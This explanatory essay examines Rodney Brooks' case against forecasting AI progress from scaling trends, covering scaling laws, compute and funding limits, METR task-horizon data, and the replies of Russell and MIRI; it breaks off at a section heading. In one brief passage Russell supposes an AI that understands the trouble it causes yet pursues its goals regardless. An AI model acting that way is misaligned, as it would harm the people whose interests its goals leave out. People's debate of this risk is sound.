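# Rodney Brooks' case against extrapolating AI progress from scaling, and the replies to it

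## Who Rodney Brooks is and what the dispute is about

Rodney Brooks is an Australian roboticist, an emeritus professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and a co-founder of several robot companies. He has worked in artificial intelligence since 1976. He argues that the recent success of deep learning, the technique behind today's chatbots and image-recognition software, does not justify predictions of rapid progress towards machines that can do whatever people can do. He thinks intelligence in the physical world depends on bodies, touch and the control of force, and he expects AI to need ideas nobody has found yet. His opponents answer that for more than a decade AI systems have improved mainly because engineers used more computation, data and parameters while keeping the same basic method. They call this scaling, and many expect it to keep improving AI considerably, in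 robots as well as in software.

### Career and commercial interests

Brooks studied mathematics at Flinders University in South Australia. Fernholz's New York Times profile, *He's the Godfather of Modern Robotics*, reports that he spent 12 hours every Sunday on the university's only mainframe computer. He began a master's degree in machine learning in January 1976, he writes in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026), the latest of his yearly reviews of his own forecasts. He received a doctorate from Stanford in 1981 and took a post at MIT in 1984. From 1997 to 2007 he directed MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and then its larger successor, the Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL), according to the biography on CSAIL's *Rodney Brooks* page.

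His early reputation came from robots modelled on insects, which have very little brainpower but move around far better than the robots of the 1980s did. In 1990 he co-founded the company that became iRobot, maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner. Two years later his MIT group started work on Cog, a robot with a roughly human upper body. His company Rethink Robotics, founded in 2008, sold thousands of Baxter and Sawyer robots, which had arms and a torso but no legs, to factories and laboratories. Brooks reports that one Sawyer in an Oregon factory had run for 35,236 hours when its owners shut it down in late 2025. He also reproduces a slide from his 1998 talks and says it is pretty much the sales pitch humanoid companies use today. Anthony Jules, Brooks' current business partner, told Fernholz that the present enthusiasm for humanoids is "kind of his fault".

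Brooks' business record is mixed. Rethink closed in October 2018. Industry observers told Fernholz that its safety mechanisms had made its robots less precise, while Brooks thinks the design was too unlike what robot buyers were used to. iRobot filed for bankruptcy in December 2025, 17 years after Brooks stepped down as its chief technology officer. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *An MIT roboticist who cofounded bankrupt robot vacuum maker iRobot* that the company's value had fallen from $3.56 billion in 2021 to about $140 million.

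Brooks founded Robust.AI with Jules in 2019 and is its chief technology officer. Its product, Carter, is a self-driving wheeled cart for warehouses and factory floors. A worker can also push it in any direction with one hand, using its force-sensitive handlebar (Winn, 2026, *Helping robots fit into the human workplace*). Brooks therefore competes with the makers of humanoid robots for customers and above all for investors. He is open about this in his much-discussed September 2025 essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, where he recalls venture capitalists asking why anyone would build robots on wheels when humanoids were going to take over most human jobs within two years. He advises investors to back special-purpose machines, which are the kind he sells. But he has also said that university researchers would get further with a fifth of the money now going into large-scale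 humanoid training, and he no longer has a research group or students who could receive any of it.

The other side has far more money at stake. Anthropic and OpenAI, which make the chatbots Claude and ChatGPT, have built their businesses on training ever larger models. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026), Anthropic's share sale implied a value of about $1.5 trillion, and OpenAI's latest target for a private valuation was $1.25 trillion. Investors valued Figure, which makes humanoid robots, at $39 billion in September 2025. If scaling slowed or failed to carry over to robots, these companies would be worth much less. This doesn't settle who is right, but it is a reason to give more weight to working machines and measured results than to forecasts from either camp.

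### How the systems work

A neural network is a large set of simple arithmetic units joined together, so that the outputs of some are the inputs of others. Each unit multiplies every input by a number, its weight, adds up the results together with one further adjustable number, the threshold, and passes the sum through a function *f* that typically squeezes it into a fixed range:

output = *f*(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + a₀)

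Here the x's are the inputs, the w's the weights and a₀ the threshold. Suppose a unit has two inputs, each either 0 or 1, with both weights at 0.6 and the threshold at −1. The sum is positive only if both inputs are 1 (0.6 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.2), so the unit responds only when both are 1. If the wiring and weights stay the same but the threshold changes to −0.5, one input is enough (0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1), so the unit responds when at least one input is 1.

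The weights and thresholds are the network's parameters. Brooks says large models have hundreds of billions of them, which take more than a terabyte to store. A program sets them during training. It runs an example through the network, compares the output with the correct one, and works backwards through the units to calculate how a small change in each parameter would alter the error, a step called backpropagation. The program then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this over an enormous number of examples.

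Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published the first computational model of a neuron in 1943, and by 1960 the engineer Bernard Widrow had described a form close to the one used now, as Brooks recounts in his August 2026 essay *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*. Deep learning means training networks with many layers of these model neurons. Earlier networks typically had two or three layers, but around 2012, networks with about a dozen overtook every rival method at labelling images.

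Google researchers introduced the transformer, a way of arranging a network, in the June 2017 paper *Attention Is All You Need*. For each word in a passage, a transformer calculates how much every other word should count when working out what that word contributes. It can do this for all the words of a training text at once, which suits modern chips and made much larger models practical. A large language model is a very large network, nearly always a transformer, trained to predict the next word or fragment of a word in a huge body of text. To write, it produces a likely next word, adds it to the text and repeats. Brooks concludes that such a model has learned probabilities of words and not facts about the world. Many researchers reply that nothing could predict words this well without also capturing many facts.

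In reinforcement learning, a system tries something and receives a numerical reward, rather than being given a correct output to copy. Training makes well-rewarded behaviour more likely. Developers use it to improve language models after the first round of training, for instance on mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. Robot makers use it too. Brooks says the dances and somersaults in humanoid videos come from this kind of practice, tuned to the particular floors and walls in the film.

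### Three claims that people run together

One claim in the dispute is that past progress can be projected forward. Its supporters point to long, regular trends, including scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size, data or training computation. Brooks' reply has become more careful than his reputation suggests. In *Does until it doesn't and doesn't until it does* (2026), posted in November, he credits neural networks and reinforcement learning with "tremendous success after success". He compares them with steam power, which transformed the world repeatedly for some two hundred years but was no use for aeroplanes. He writes that current methods may also stop producing advances, and that nobody knows when, or how far they can go first. This is a good argument against certainty, but it gives no reason to expect a slowdown in any particular year. It also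 fits poorly with the book Brooks told Fernholz he plans to write, on why people will not create intelligence artificially for another 300 years.

A separate claim is that intelligence doesn't require a body. Whether that is true depends a lot on what "intelligence" covers. Brooks has spent forty years on robots that act in the world, and he maintains that helping a frail person out of bed, for example, requires controlling forces and inertia, a skill that no amount of description can replace. But he concedes that language models became fluent without any experience of the world, which researchers had long expected a machine would need to use words well. He says he was among those stunned by this.

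The remaining claim is that AI can keep advancing on present methods, without new ideas. Brooks doubts this. He predicts many attempts to replace the model neuron, the way networks arrange these neurons and the way they learn, but no clear winner by 2036. His reason in the January scorecard is that training costs billions of dollars and the finished models are too big for a phone or a cheap robot. These problems show that a replacement would be useful, but not that AI needs one to advance.

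A person can accept any of these claims and reject another. Someone who trusts the trend may still think new ideas are necessary, because the trend already includes new ideas such as the transformer, which arrived five years after deep learning's breakthrough in images. Someone who is sure that present methods would eventually be enough may still refuse to extrapolate the trend, since money, electricity or data could run short first. A person can also expect a program with no body to match the best scientists at desk work and doubt that today's robots will learn to make a bed.

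The clearest case is the humanoid companies, such as Figure and Tesla, which disagree with Brooks about method rather than about whether a body is necessary. They are betting that a neural network can learn to use hands from large amounts of video of people using theirs. Evidence for one claim can therefore have no bearing on another. A language model that writes good software is strong evidence against the idea that all intelligence needs a body, but little evidence about whether a robot can learn how hard to grip an egg by watching people do it.

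### The main participants

Rich Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for work on reinforcement learning, holds that general methods using more computation beat methods built on human knowledge. He named this thesis the Bitter Lesson. Elon Musk expects Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, to be on sale to the public by the end of 2027. Figure's chief executive argues for one humanoid with a general interface instead of millions of specialised machines. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said in January 2026 that humanoids would reach human-level ability within the year, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news-site summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

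Several equally experienced people take positions in between or agree with Brooks on only one point. Yann LeCun, one of the founders of deep learning, says that none of the humanoid companies knows how to make its robots smart enough to be useful, and that what worked for language does not work for robotics. Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics, which makes humanoids itself, calls the premise that more training data is the answer fundamentally flawed, *Media Monitor* reports. Agility's chief technology officer, Pras Velagapudi, told Fernholz that Brooks makes many good points but is wrong to think general-purpose robots need human-level dexterity to be worth having. The robotics researcher Chris Paxton says he disagrees with the dexterity essay.

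### Where things stand in December 2026

Language models now converse fluently, answer questions on most subjects and write working software. Robots are further behind and do best at jobs chosen to suit them. Boston Dynamics' warehouse robot, Stretch, has unloaded more than 50 million boxes and handles about 800,000 a week, according to Robotics & Automation News' *Boston Dynamics says its Stretch robots have autonomously unloaded 50 million boxes* (2026). Popa's *Sereact's two-armed robots start sorting Zalando returns in Europe* (2026) reports that the robots have begun sorting returned clothes for the retailer in Germany and Poland; Sereact's chief executive calls returns the hardest handling problem in fashion logistics. Humanoid makers shipped an estimated 16,500 machines in the third quarter of 2026, more than four times as many as a year earlier, but most humanoids are still research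 models, showpieces or early factory and warehouse workers, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *What is a humanoid robot?* (2026). In August, The Information's *Robots Are in Their GPT-2 Era* listed untangling cables and chopping vegetables among the simple tasks that AI-powered robots still struggled to do.

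## Exponential trends and when they can be projected forward

Brooks made his fullest case against extrapolation in an essay of September 2017, *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI*. Part of the provocation was a news story claiming that robots would take half of today's jobs within 10 to 20 years. Its chart showed a million American grounds and maintenance workers shrinking to 50,000. Brooks replied that the number of robots then doing this work was zero, and so was the number of realistic demonstrations. He traced such forecasts to seven errors:

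1. People overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run (Amara's law, after the futurist Roy Amara).
2. They treat a technology far beyond present understanding as magic without limits, so that nobody can refute any claim about it.
3. They see a machine perform one task and credit it with the wider competence of a person who can do that task.
4. They hear a word such as "learn", which covers many different abilities in people, and assume the machine has them all.
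5. They assume that a past exponential trend will continue.
6. They picture today's world with one new invention dropped into it, as Hollywood films do, and forget that everything else will have changed too.
7. They expect factories and vehicles to take up new technology as quickly as websites do.

Brooks used the list again in a later keynote, which Wladawsky-Berger (2024) describes. He uses it to dispute the predicted dates for AI progress, not to argue that AI must fail. In the essay, he grants that human-level AI is possible in principle and that people are probably underestimating what AI will do in the long run.

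### Exponentialism and the iPod

Brooks calls the fifth error exponentialism. A quantity grows exponentially if it multiplies by the same factor in each equal period of time, for example by doubling every year. The best-known case is Moore's law. In 1965 the engineer Gordon Moore projected four data points ten years ahead and predicted that the number of components on a microchip would double every year. The doubling continued for about fifty years, although each doubling eventually took more than two years.

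Brooks thinks this happened because a digital chip only has to register whether a charge is present. Engineers can keep halving the number of electrons without changing the result, until so few are left that quantum effects interfere. Few other technologies can shrink so far and still do the same job.

Brooks gives three reasons why exponential growth can fail. It may reach a physical limit, as Moore's law eventually did. Customers may stop wanting more. Or the process may never have been exponential.

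His example of customers losing interest is at his own expense. While he was running CSAIL he had to help raise money for more than 90 research groups, and he wanted to show sponsors how fast technology was changing. (In 2004 he had also written a magazine article called *The Other Exponentials*, about technologies besides microchips that were improving at remarkable speed.) He used the memory of the iPod, Apple's portable music player, at a price of about $400:

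| Year | Memory in gigabytes |
|---|---|
| 2003 | 10 |
| 2004 | 20 |
| 2005 | 40 |
| 2006 | 80 |
| 2007 | 160 |

These figures fit an exponential formula exactly:

memory in year *t* = 10 × 2^(*t* − 2003) gigabytes

Brooks would extend the series a few years and ask what people were going to do with so much memory in their pockets. Ten more doublings after 2007 give 160 × 1,024, or roughly 160,000 gigabytes by 2017. The top iPhone of 2017 had 256 gigabytes and cost more than $400, while the top iPod had 128 gigabytes, less than the 2007 model. The projection was more than 600 times too high even for the phone. Growth stopped once an iPod could hold any reasonable person's whole music collection.

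The example shows how little a perfect fit proves, but it is less useful as a guide to AI because what stopped growing was a feature of one product. Storage kept getting cheaper, but manufacturers had no reason to put more of it into a music player. AI would stop in the same way only if customers had no use for a more capable system, and it is hard to say what would correspond to a complete music collection.

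### Deep learning as a single event

Brooks does not think AI progress was exponential to begin with. He called the success of deep learning "an isolated event", which had been thirty years in the making and which nobody had predicted. After its breakthrough in images, many people expected further jumps of the same size at regular intervals. Brooks wrote that more such events might follow, but that no law fixes how often, and that AI research has no underlying physical process like the one that drove Moore's law.

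This was a fair reading of the evidence at the time, three months after the transformer was introduced, but it has held up less well since. Brooks wrote in the same essay that no program could understand a page of computer code as well as a student one month into a first programming course. Language models now complete software tasks that take professional programmers hours. Some of that progress came from unpredictable steps of the kind he had in mind, most importantly the transformer. But developers also found scaling laws, which let them estimate the benefit of a larger model before building it.

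### The scaling laws of 2020 and 2022

The error these laws predict is called the loss. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, meaning a word or a fragment of one. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If that probability was 1 in 10, the loss is about 2.3, and if it was 1 in 2, the loss is about 0.7. Researchers average the loss over a large amount of text the model has not seen.

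Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. As long as the model had enough data and training, its loss followed a power law:

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

Here N is the number of parameters and N_c is a constant, about 8.8 × 10¹³. The loss depended in the same way on the amount of data, with an exponent of 0.095, and on training computation, with an exponent of 0.050 if developers divided it well between model size and data. The network's shape hardly mattered. A very wide network with 6 layers came within 3 percent of the loss of a narrower one with 48.

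Multiplying the parameters by ten multiplies the predicted loss by 10^(−0.076), or 0.84, a cut of about 16 percent. Doubling them cuts it by about 5 percent, and halving the loss would take around 9,000 times as many parameters. Computation gives even smaller returns. Ten times as much cuts the loss by 11 percent, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much.

These gains were modest for the money but dependable, and their dependability is the strongest part of the case for scaling. The computation trend held over eight orders of magnitude, far more than the iPod's sixteenfold growth. Kaplan and colleagues compared their formulas to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without tracking individual molecules.

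Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind found a mistake in the advice of Kaplan and colleagues, who had told developers with ten times the computation to make the model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much data. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion, were both trained on about 300 billion tokens. The DeepMind group trained more than 400 models and concluded, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, that parameters and data should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for ten times the computation. Kaplan's team had used the same training schedule for runs of every length, which made training on less data look less effective than it was. Many of its models were also very small.

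Hoffmann and colleagues wrote the loss as a sum:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

D is the number of training tokens, and A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the results. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, since nobody can predict every next word. Chinchilla, built to test the recipe, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter, using the same amount of computation as Gopher. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent and Gopher 60.0. Professional-standard forecasters had expected the best score to reach only 63.4 percent by June 2023, more than a year after Chinchilla's result.

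*Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) reconstructed part of the data and questioned the fitted constants and their confidence intervals. Hoffmann and colleagues had given a remarkably narrow range, 0.454 to 0.455, for one exponent derived from the formula. But two of their other methods, which did not rely on this fit, also supported growing parameters and data equally. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey from October, still describes doubling a model's size or its data as reducing the loss by only a few percent.

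The correction is a reason for caution about extending any scaling rule, because developers had planned some of their largest models around one that came partly from the way one team ran its experiments. It also supports the case for scaling, because the error had made scaling look less effective than it was.

Kaplan and colleagues expected the trend to break down by around 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, give or take a factor of ten, because two of their formulas contradicted each other at that point. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for the model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶. The contradiction arose because the 2020 recipe gave large models too little data, and the 2022 recipe mostly removes that contradiction. The loss still can't fall below the floor E.

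Brooks is right that nobody has identified a process behind the trend that would keep it going. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) describes the reason for the power law as still unclear. The law can still be useful, as the gas laws were to engineers before physicists could explain them. But without an explanation, nobody can work out in advance where it will stop holding.

### From a scaling law to a forecast

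A scaling law relates loss to inputs and does not include time. Its returns diminish, since each further 11 percent cut in loss takes ten times as much computation as the one before. Steady progress therefore requires inputs to multiply every year.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training computation for the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, with the 2020 exponent of 0.050, the loss falls by about 8 percent a year. If developers had instead added the same amount of computation every year, so that training computation went 1, 5, 9, 13 rather than 1, 5, 25, 125, the annual fall would be less than 2 percent by the fourth year and would keep shrinking.

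Anyone who forecasts rapid progress from scaling assumes that inputs will keep multiplying, that the scaling law will hold at untested sizes, and that lower loss will bring more useful abilities. Brooks' physical and commercial reasons why exponentials end apply most directly to the first assumption.

### Limits on chips, power, money and data

According to Epoch AI, the computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, and there are weak signs of a further slowdown. Training runs have been growing twice as fast. They can continue to do so for a while by running longer and using a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had only 20 to 30 percent of AI computing power in 2025. But no share can exceed 100 percent, so eventually training can grow no faster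 than the supply of chips.

Longer training runs have provided about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018, but they will soon stop contributing too. Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, and it expects runs for the leading models to reach that length around 2027.

Construction time also limits how fast computing power can grow. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, but Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives one to three years as typical for very large sites, which can draw more than a gigawatt. The computing power of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024 and now equals that of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. At that pace it would reach about 6 million by January 2028, but the largest site in Epoch AI's projections for that date, Meta's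 Hyperion, would have 3.7 million. Companies could still announce a larger site or link several together, but they have little time left to build by then.

Money may run short sooner than electricity. Training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, a company that spends $1 billion on a training run today would spend $150 billion on one in four years. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations by the third quarter. Companies in that position have to draw on savings, borrow or raise money from investors, who can stop providing it.

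AI customers show no sign yet of having enough, which was the problem the iPod ran into. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. But customers who want more of today's AI won't necessarily pay for the next model to be ten times larger.

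Data is harder to assess. Hoffmann and colleagues projected that a model with 10 trillion parameters would need 216 trillion tokens, more than 150 times what Chinchilla used. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* (2024) considered data alongside power, chip manufacturing and delays in moving information around very large systems. It concluded that training runs of 2 × 10²⁹ operations, 400 times the size of Grok 4's, would probably be feasible by 2030. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' 2022 recipe, a run of that size would need roughly 800 trillion tokens. The study assessed technical feasibility, and Epoch AI noted that developers would have to be willing to invest hundreds of billions of dollars.

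Based on these figures, training computation will probably keep growing until 2030, but by less than fivefold a year. That would slow progress from scaling but not end it. A sudden stop is also possible, most likely because investors lose confidence.

### Whether a lower loss means more ability

Kaplan and colleagues wrote that researchers still had to find out whether improvements in loss would lead to improvements on useful tasks. They generally do, but the gains are uneven. Chinchilla beat Gopher in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects, matched it in two and did worse in four, including formal logic and college mathematics.

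In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reexamined existing results to see how well loss predicts performance on particular tasks. The results closely fitted a simple linear trend in only 39 percent of cases, and apparently harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes some of the other patterns. On some tasks an ability appears abruptly as models grow, while on others larger models do worse, or get worse before they get better.

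*Small-Scale Experiments* also reports that loss does track ability, even across different network designs, if the training data stays the same. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) adds that accuracy often rises predictably with computation under controlled conditions. Commercial models rarely meet these conditions, because developers change the data and then train the models further, for example to follow instructions. This can greatly improve a model's performance without any change in the initial training computation.

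This makes it risky to promise that a model of a certain size will be able to do a certain job, but it gives little reason to doubt that larger models will be more capable overall. It also does not favour pessimists, who have no more warning than optimists if an ability appears abruptly.

The link between size and ability came into serious doubt in late 2024, when headlines declared scaling dead. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* says that OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, was widely seen as a disappointment. But OpenAI had already introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, in September 2024. Since then, the best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many tests, has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. This acceleration came from a change of method, which fits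 Brooks' picture of separate advances. The change also gave developers a new way to turn computation into ability when many commentators thought the old one was failing.

### The length of tasks that models complete

The best-known evidence for exponential progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and is based on the length of tasks a model can complete rather than on loss. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records their times. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time a person needs. The model's time horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which that chance drops to 50 percent.

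A two-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for two hours or can do every task a person could do in that time. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

In METR's original data, the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, or roughly ten times. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* introduced a larger set of tasks, on which the doubling time since 2023 is a little over four months.

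METR has since begun to run out of suitable tasks. In its latest log update, in May 2026, it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. It had no figures for several other recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. This makes it harder to tell whether growth is slowing, because that depends on measuring the newest models.

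METR's estimates already had weaknesses. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the others. For Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon, the upper end of the confidence interval was 2.3 times the central estimate. The tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and results that a computer can score. METR found that models do much worse when people judge the work as a whole. It did find similar exponential trends in other fields, although the horizons differed greatly.

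METR fits an exponential rather than an S-shaped curve, which levels off at a ceiling. Its reasons are that it has seen no slowdown, and that the early part of an S-curve looks so much like an exponential that the data can't show where the ceiling is. Brooks makes the same point about exponentials in general. On a standard S-curve, the growth rate is

growth rate = r × (1 − x/K)

where r is the rate at the start, x is the present level and K is the ceiling. When x has reached a tenth of K, growth is only a tenth slower than at the start, so a doubling time of 4 months has lengthened to about 4.4. Measurements as uncertain as METR's would probably miss that. The horizon could therefore be heading for a ceiling just ten times higher than today's level, and the graph would look much as it does now. It would look the same if there were no ceiling at all.

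Whether progress looks exponential also depends on the scale. Progress since 2024 is exponential in METR's hours but linear in Epoch AI's index points, and the inputs to both have grown exponentially. Neither scale is obviously the true measure of intelligence. METR's trend is still good evidence that models have become much more useful for software work, and it is far harder to dismiss than the five-year iPod trend. It isn't direct evidence about robots, whose scaling laws are a separate question.

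### Replies from writers on AI risk

Three years before the 2017 essay, Brooks argued about forecasting with people who worry about advanced AI. *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of machines far more capable than people, prompted the debate. In November 2014 Edge.org published *The Myth Of AI*, a discussion built around a talk by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, with contributions from Brooks and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. Lanier argued that accelerating progress doesn't prove a goal is near if nobody knows how far away it is.

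In a blog post that month, Brooks used aircraft to explain why faster computers would not be enough. People had been building winged flying machines for over a century, but researchers had only recently made one land on a branch as a bird does. Computers helped, but the advance came from working out the mathematics of stalling wings. He also cited a study of 95 predictions of human-level AI, which found that experts did no better than anyone else and tended to put its arrival 15 to 25 years away. He concluded that nobody knows when it will arrive. He told readers to relax, because with spectacular luck AI might have the intentionality of a lizard within thirty years.

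Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, answered with an example from physics. On September 11, 1933, Ernest Rutherford, a leading authority on radioactivity, dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". The next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell wrote that the gap between an expert's denial and the breakthrough may be "measured not in centuries, as Rod Brooks suggests, but in hours".

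The story shows that a confident expert can be wrong. But Russell chose an extreme case, and many technologies that experts called distant have stayed distant. Szilard's idea also took nine years to become a working reactor. The story fits Brooks' view that breakthroughs are isolated and unpredictable, but it undermines his confidence that this one is centuries away.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI, replied to the Edge discussion in *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014). In January 2015, Rob Bensinger answered Brooks directly in MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines*. Bensinger called Brooks' point about aircraft and computing power "entirely correct", but denied that it applied to Bostrom, who had not based his argument on Moore's law and gave later dates more weight than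 most experts did. In a 2013 survey, leading AI researchers put the chance of human-level AI at 10 percent by 2024 and 50 percent by 2050.

Bensinger's main objection was that Brooks couldn't say both that nobody knows when human-level AI will arrive and that it is certainly far off. He added that someone in 1850 could reasonably have doubted that people would soon fly, but had no grounds for saying that flight was centuries away. Kaj Sotala, who co-wrote the study Brooks had cited, had already made the same objection in a comment on the blog post.

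This objection succeeds. If breakthroughs are unpredictable, a long wait is as hard to predict as a short one, so Brooks needs other support for the 300-year estimate he still gives. He could answer that he has seen for himself how hard the remaining problems are. That is a real argument, but it rests on his judgement of those problems, not on his account of exponentials.

In 2019 Russell returned to Brooks, this time to dispute a claim in the seven-errors essay that no program could be clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of its goals without understanding the trouble it was causing. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, Russell replied that a machine might understand the trouble and carry on anyway, because its designers had left the things people cared about out of its goals. Russell is right to separate understanding a harm from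 having a reason to avoid it, which Brooks had treated as the same thing.

None of that establishes when such a machine might exist, and Russell does not rely on an early date. Brooks would therefore still need to answer him even if he were entirely right about exponentials. Russell argues that if astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start on a defence, because nobody could say how long the work would take.

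## What success at one task shows about wider ability

Any forecast of AI progress starts from an estimate of what today's systems can do, and Brooks thinks people get that estimate wrong too. The third of the seven errors he lists is mistaking performance for competence. Performance is success at a particular task, and competence is the wider ability that people infer from it.

People constantly judge one another's wider ability from a single task, as Brooks (2017) points out. A traveller who asks a stranger for directions and gets a confident, sensible reply will go on to ask how to pay on the buses. People also generalise from failures. A customer who asks a hardware-store employee for electrical fittings and is sent to the garden tools will ask somebody else about bathroom fixtures.

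Suppose someone looks at a photograph and says it shows people playing Frisbee in a park. Anyone listening would assume that the speaker also knows what shape a Frisbee is, roughly how far a person can throw one, and whether a three-month-old baby can play. The image-labelling systems of 2017 routinely produced captions like this one, but they could only label images and couldn't answer any of those questions.

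Brooks had made the same point two years earlier, in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (2015), about a program that correctly labelled a picture of a baby with a stuffed toy. The program could locate the baby only roughly within the picture. A collage of baby parts could have fooled it, and it would have been useless for telling a robot where to hold a bottle. He even denied that chess programs are competent at chess. They beat every human player, but they cannot explain why one kind of move is better than another, so they cannot teach the game except by playing it.

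### The argument in premises

Brooks' reasoning has two premises and a conclusion:

1. In people, related abilities usually go together, so success at one task is good evidence of ability at others.
2. Machines lack this link, because engineers can build a system that does one task well and can do nothing else.
3. Therefore, a machine's success at a task is no reason to credit it with the wider ability of a person who can do the same task.

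The conclusion follows, but it only removes one reason to think a machine is competent, and gives no reason to think it isn't. The only way to find out is to try the machine on the related tasks.

Whether the second premise is true also depends on the machine. It was plainly true of a program that could only write captions. It is less obviously true of a language model, which has trained on text about nearly everything people do and can attempt any question. Chatbots that accept images can now answer all of Brooks' questions about Frisbees.

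There is some evidence that language models that are good at one task tend to be good at others. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks down the scores behind Epoch AI's capabilities index. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 points in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. The best overall score has recently risen by 14 points a year, so that three-point gap equals less than three months of progress. A model that leads in one of these fields is therefore not far behind in the other.

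Computers can score results in mathematics and software, so AI systems are easy to test and train in both fields. Success there is a poor guide to how well they would do work that only a person can judge.

### The fast talker

Brooks has applied the argument to language models since soon after ChatGPT appeared. In a 2023 interview with IEEE Spectrum, quoted in KOAA's *Researcher Rodney Brooks says current AI intelligence is overrated*, he conceded that the models were "a little surprising" and took their fluency as a sign that much of human language is rote. He later stated the argument as a law in *Rodney Brooks' Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence*: people who see an AI system perform a task immediately estimate its competence in related areas, and usually estimate it far too high. He added that language models "do not reason, by any reasonable definition of reason".

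In May 2025 Brooks compared chatbots to a con artist whose fast talking makes people think there is more to him than there is. He explains in *Parallels between Generative AI and Humanoid Robots* why people are fooled. A person who speaks fluently can usually reason and tell true statements from false ones, so listeners assume that a fluent chatbot can too, and conclude that it could do any office job. Brooks thinks it can only predict likely next words. He says that many academics and investors are betting their papers and money on reasoning having emerged somewhere in the model's weights.

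Brooks makes a related claim in his January 2026 scorecard, that a language model produces something that "sounds like an answer" rather than an answer. He mentions lawyers and judges whose documents cited precedents that a model had made up. He also describes first using ChatGPT to help adapt a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, to Apple's M1 chip. ChatGPT listed Apple library functions to call and the arguments to give them. The names looked just like Apple's real ones, but the functions did not exist. When he asked for the documentation, ChatGPT replied that they did not exist and apologised.

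Brooks thinks the remedy is to restrict what a model can do and surround it with software that controls it. "More training doesn't make things better necessarily," he writes. "Boxing things in does." One of his examples is Google's Gemini, which now links to real sources so that people can check its answers.

Brooks' best example is coding assistants. He says they have improved rapidly and no longer give programmers the sort of trouble he had with ChatGPT, and he calls this "real progress", although in a narrow field. This is a significant concession, because in 2017 he wrote that no program understood code as well as a beginner.

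Boxing in a model is hard to separate from training it, however. A coding assistant can compile what it has written, see that a function does not exist and try again, which is a good example of a box. But developers can also use the same check as a reward in reinforcement learning, and this has made more training useful in programming, because the next model makes fewer such mistakes to begin with.

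### Mathematics as a test of the comparison

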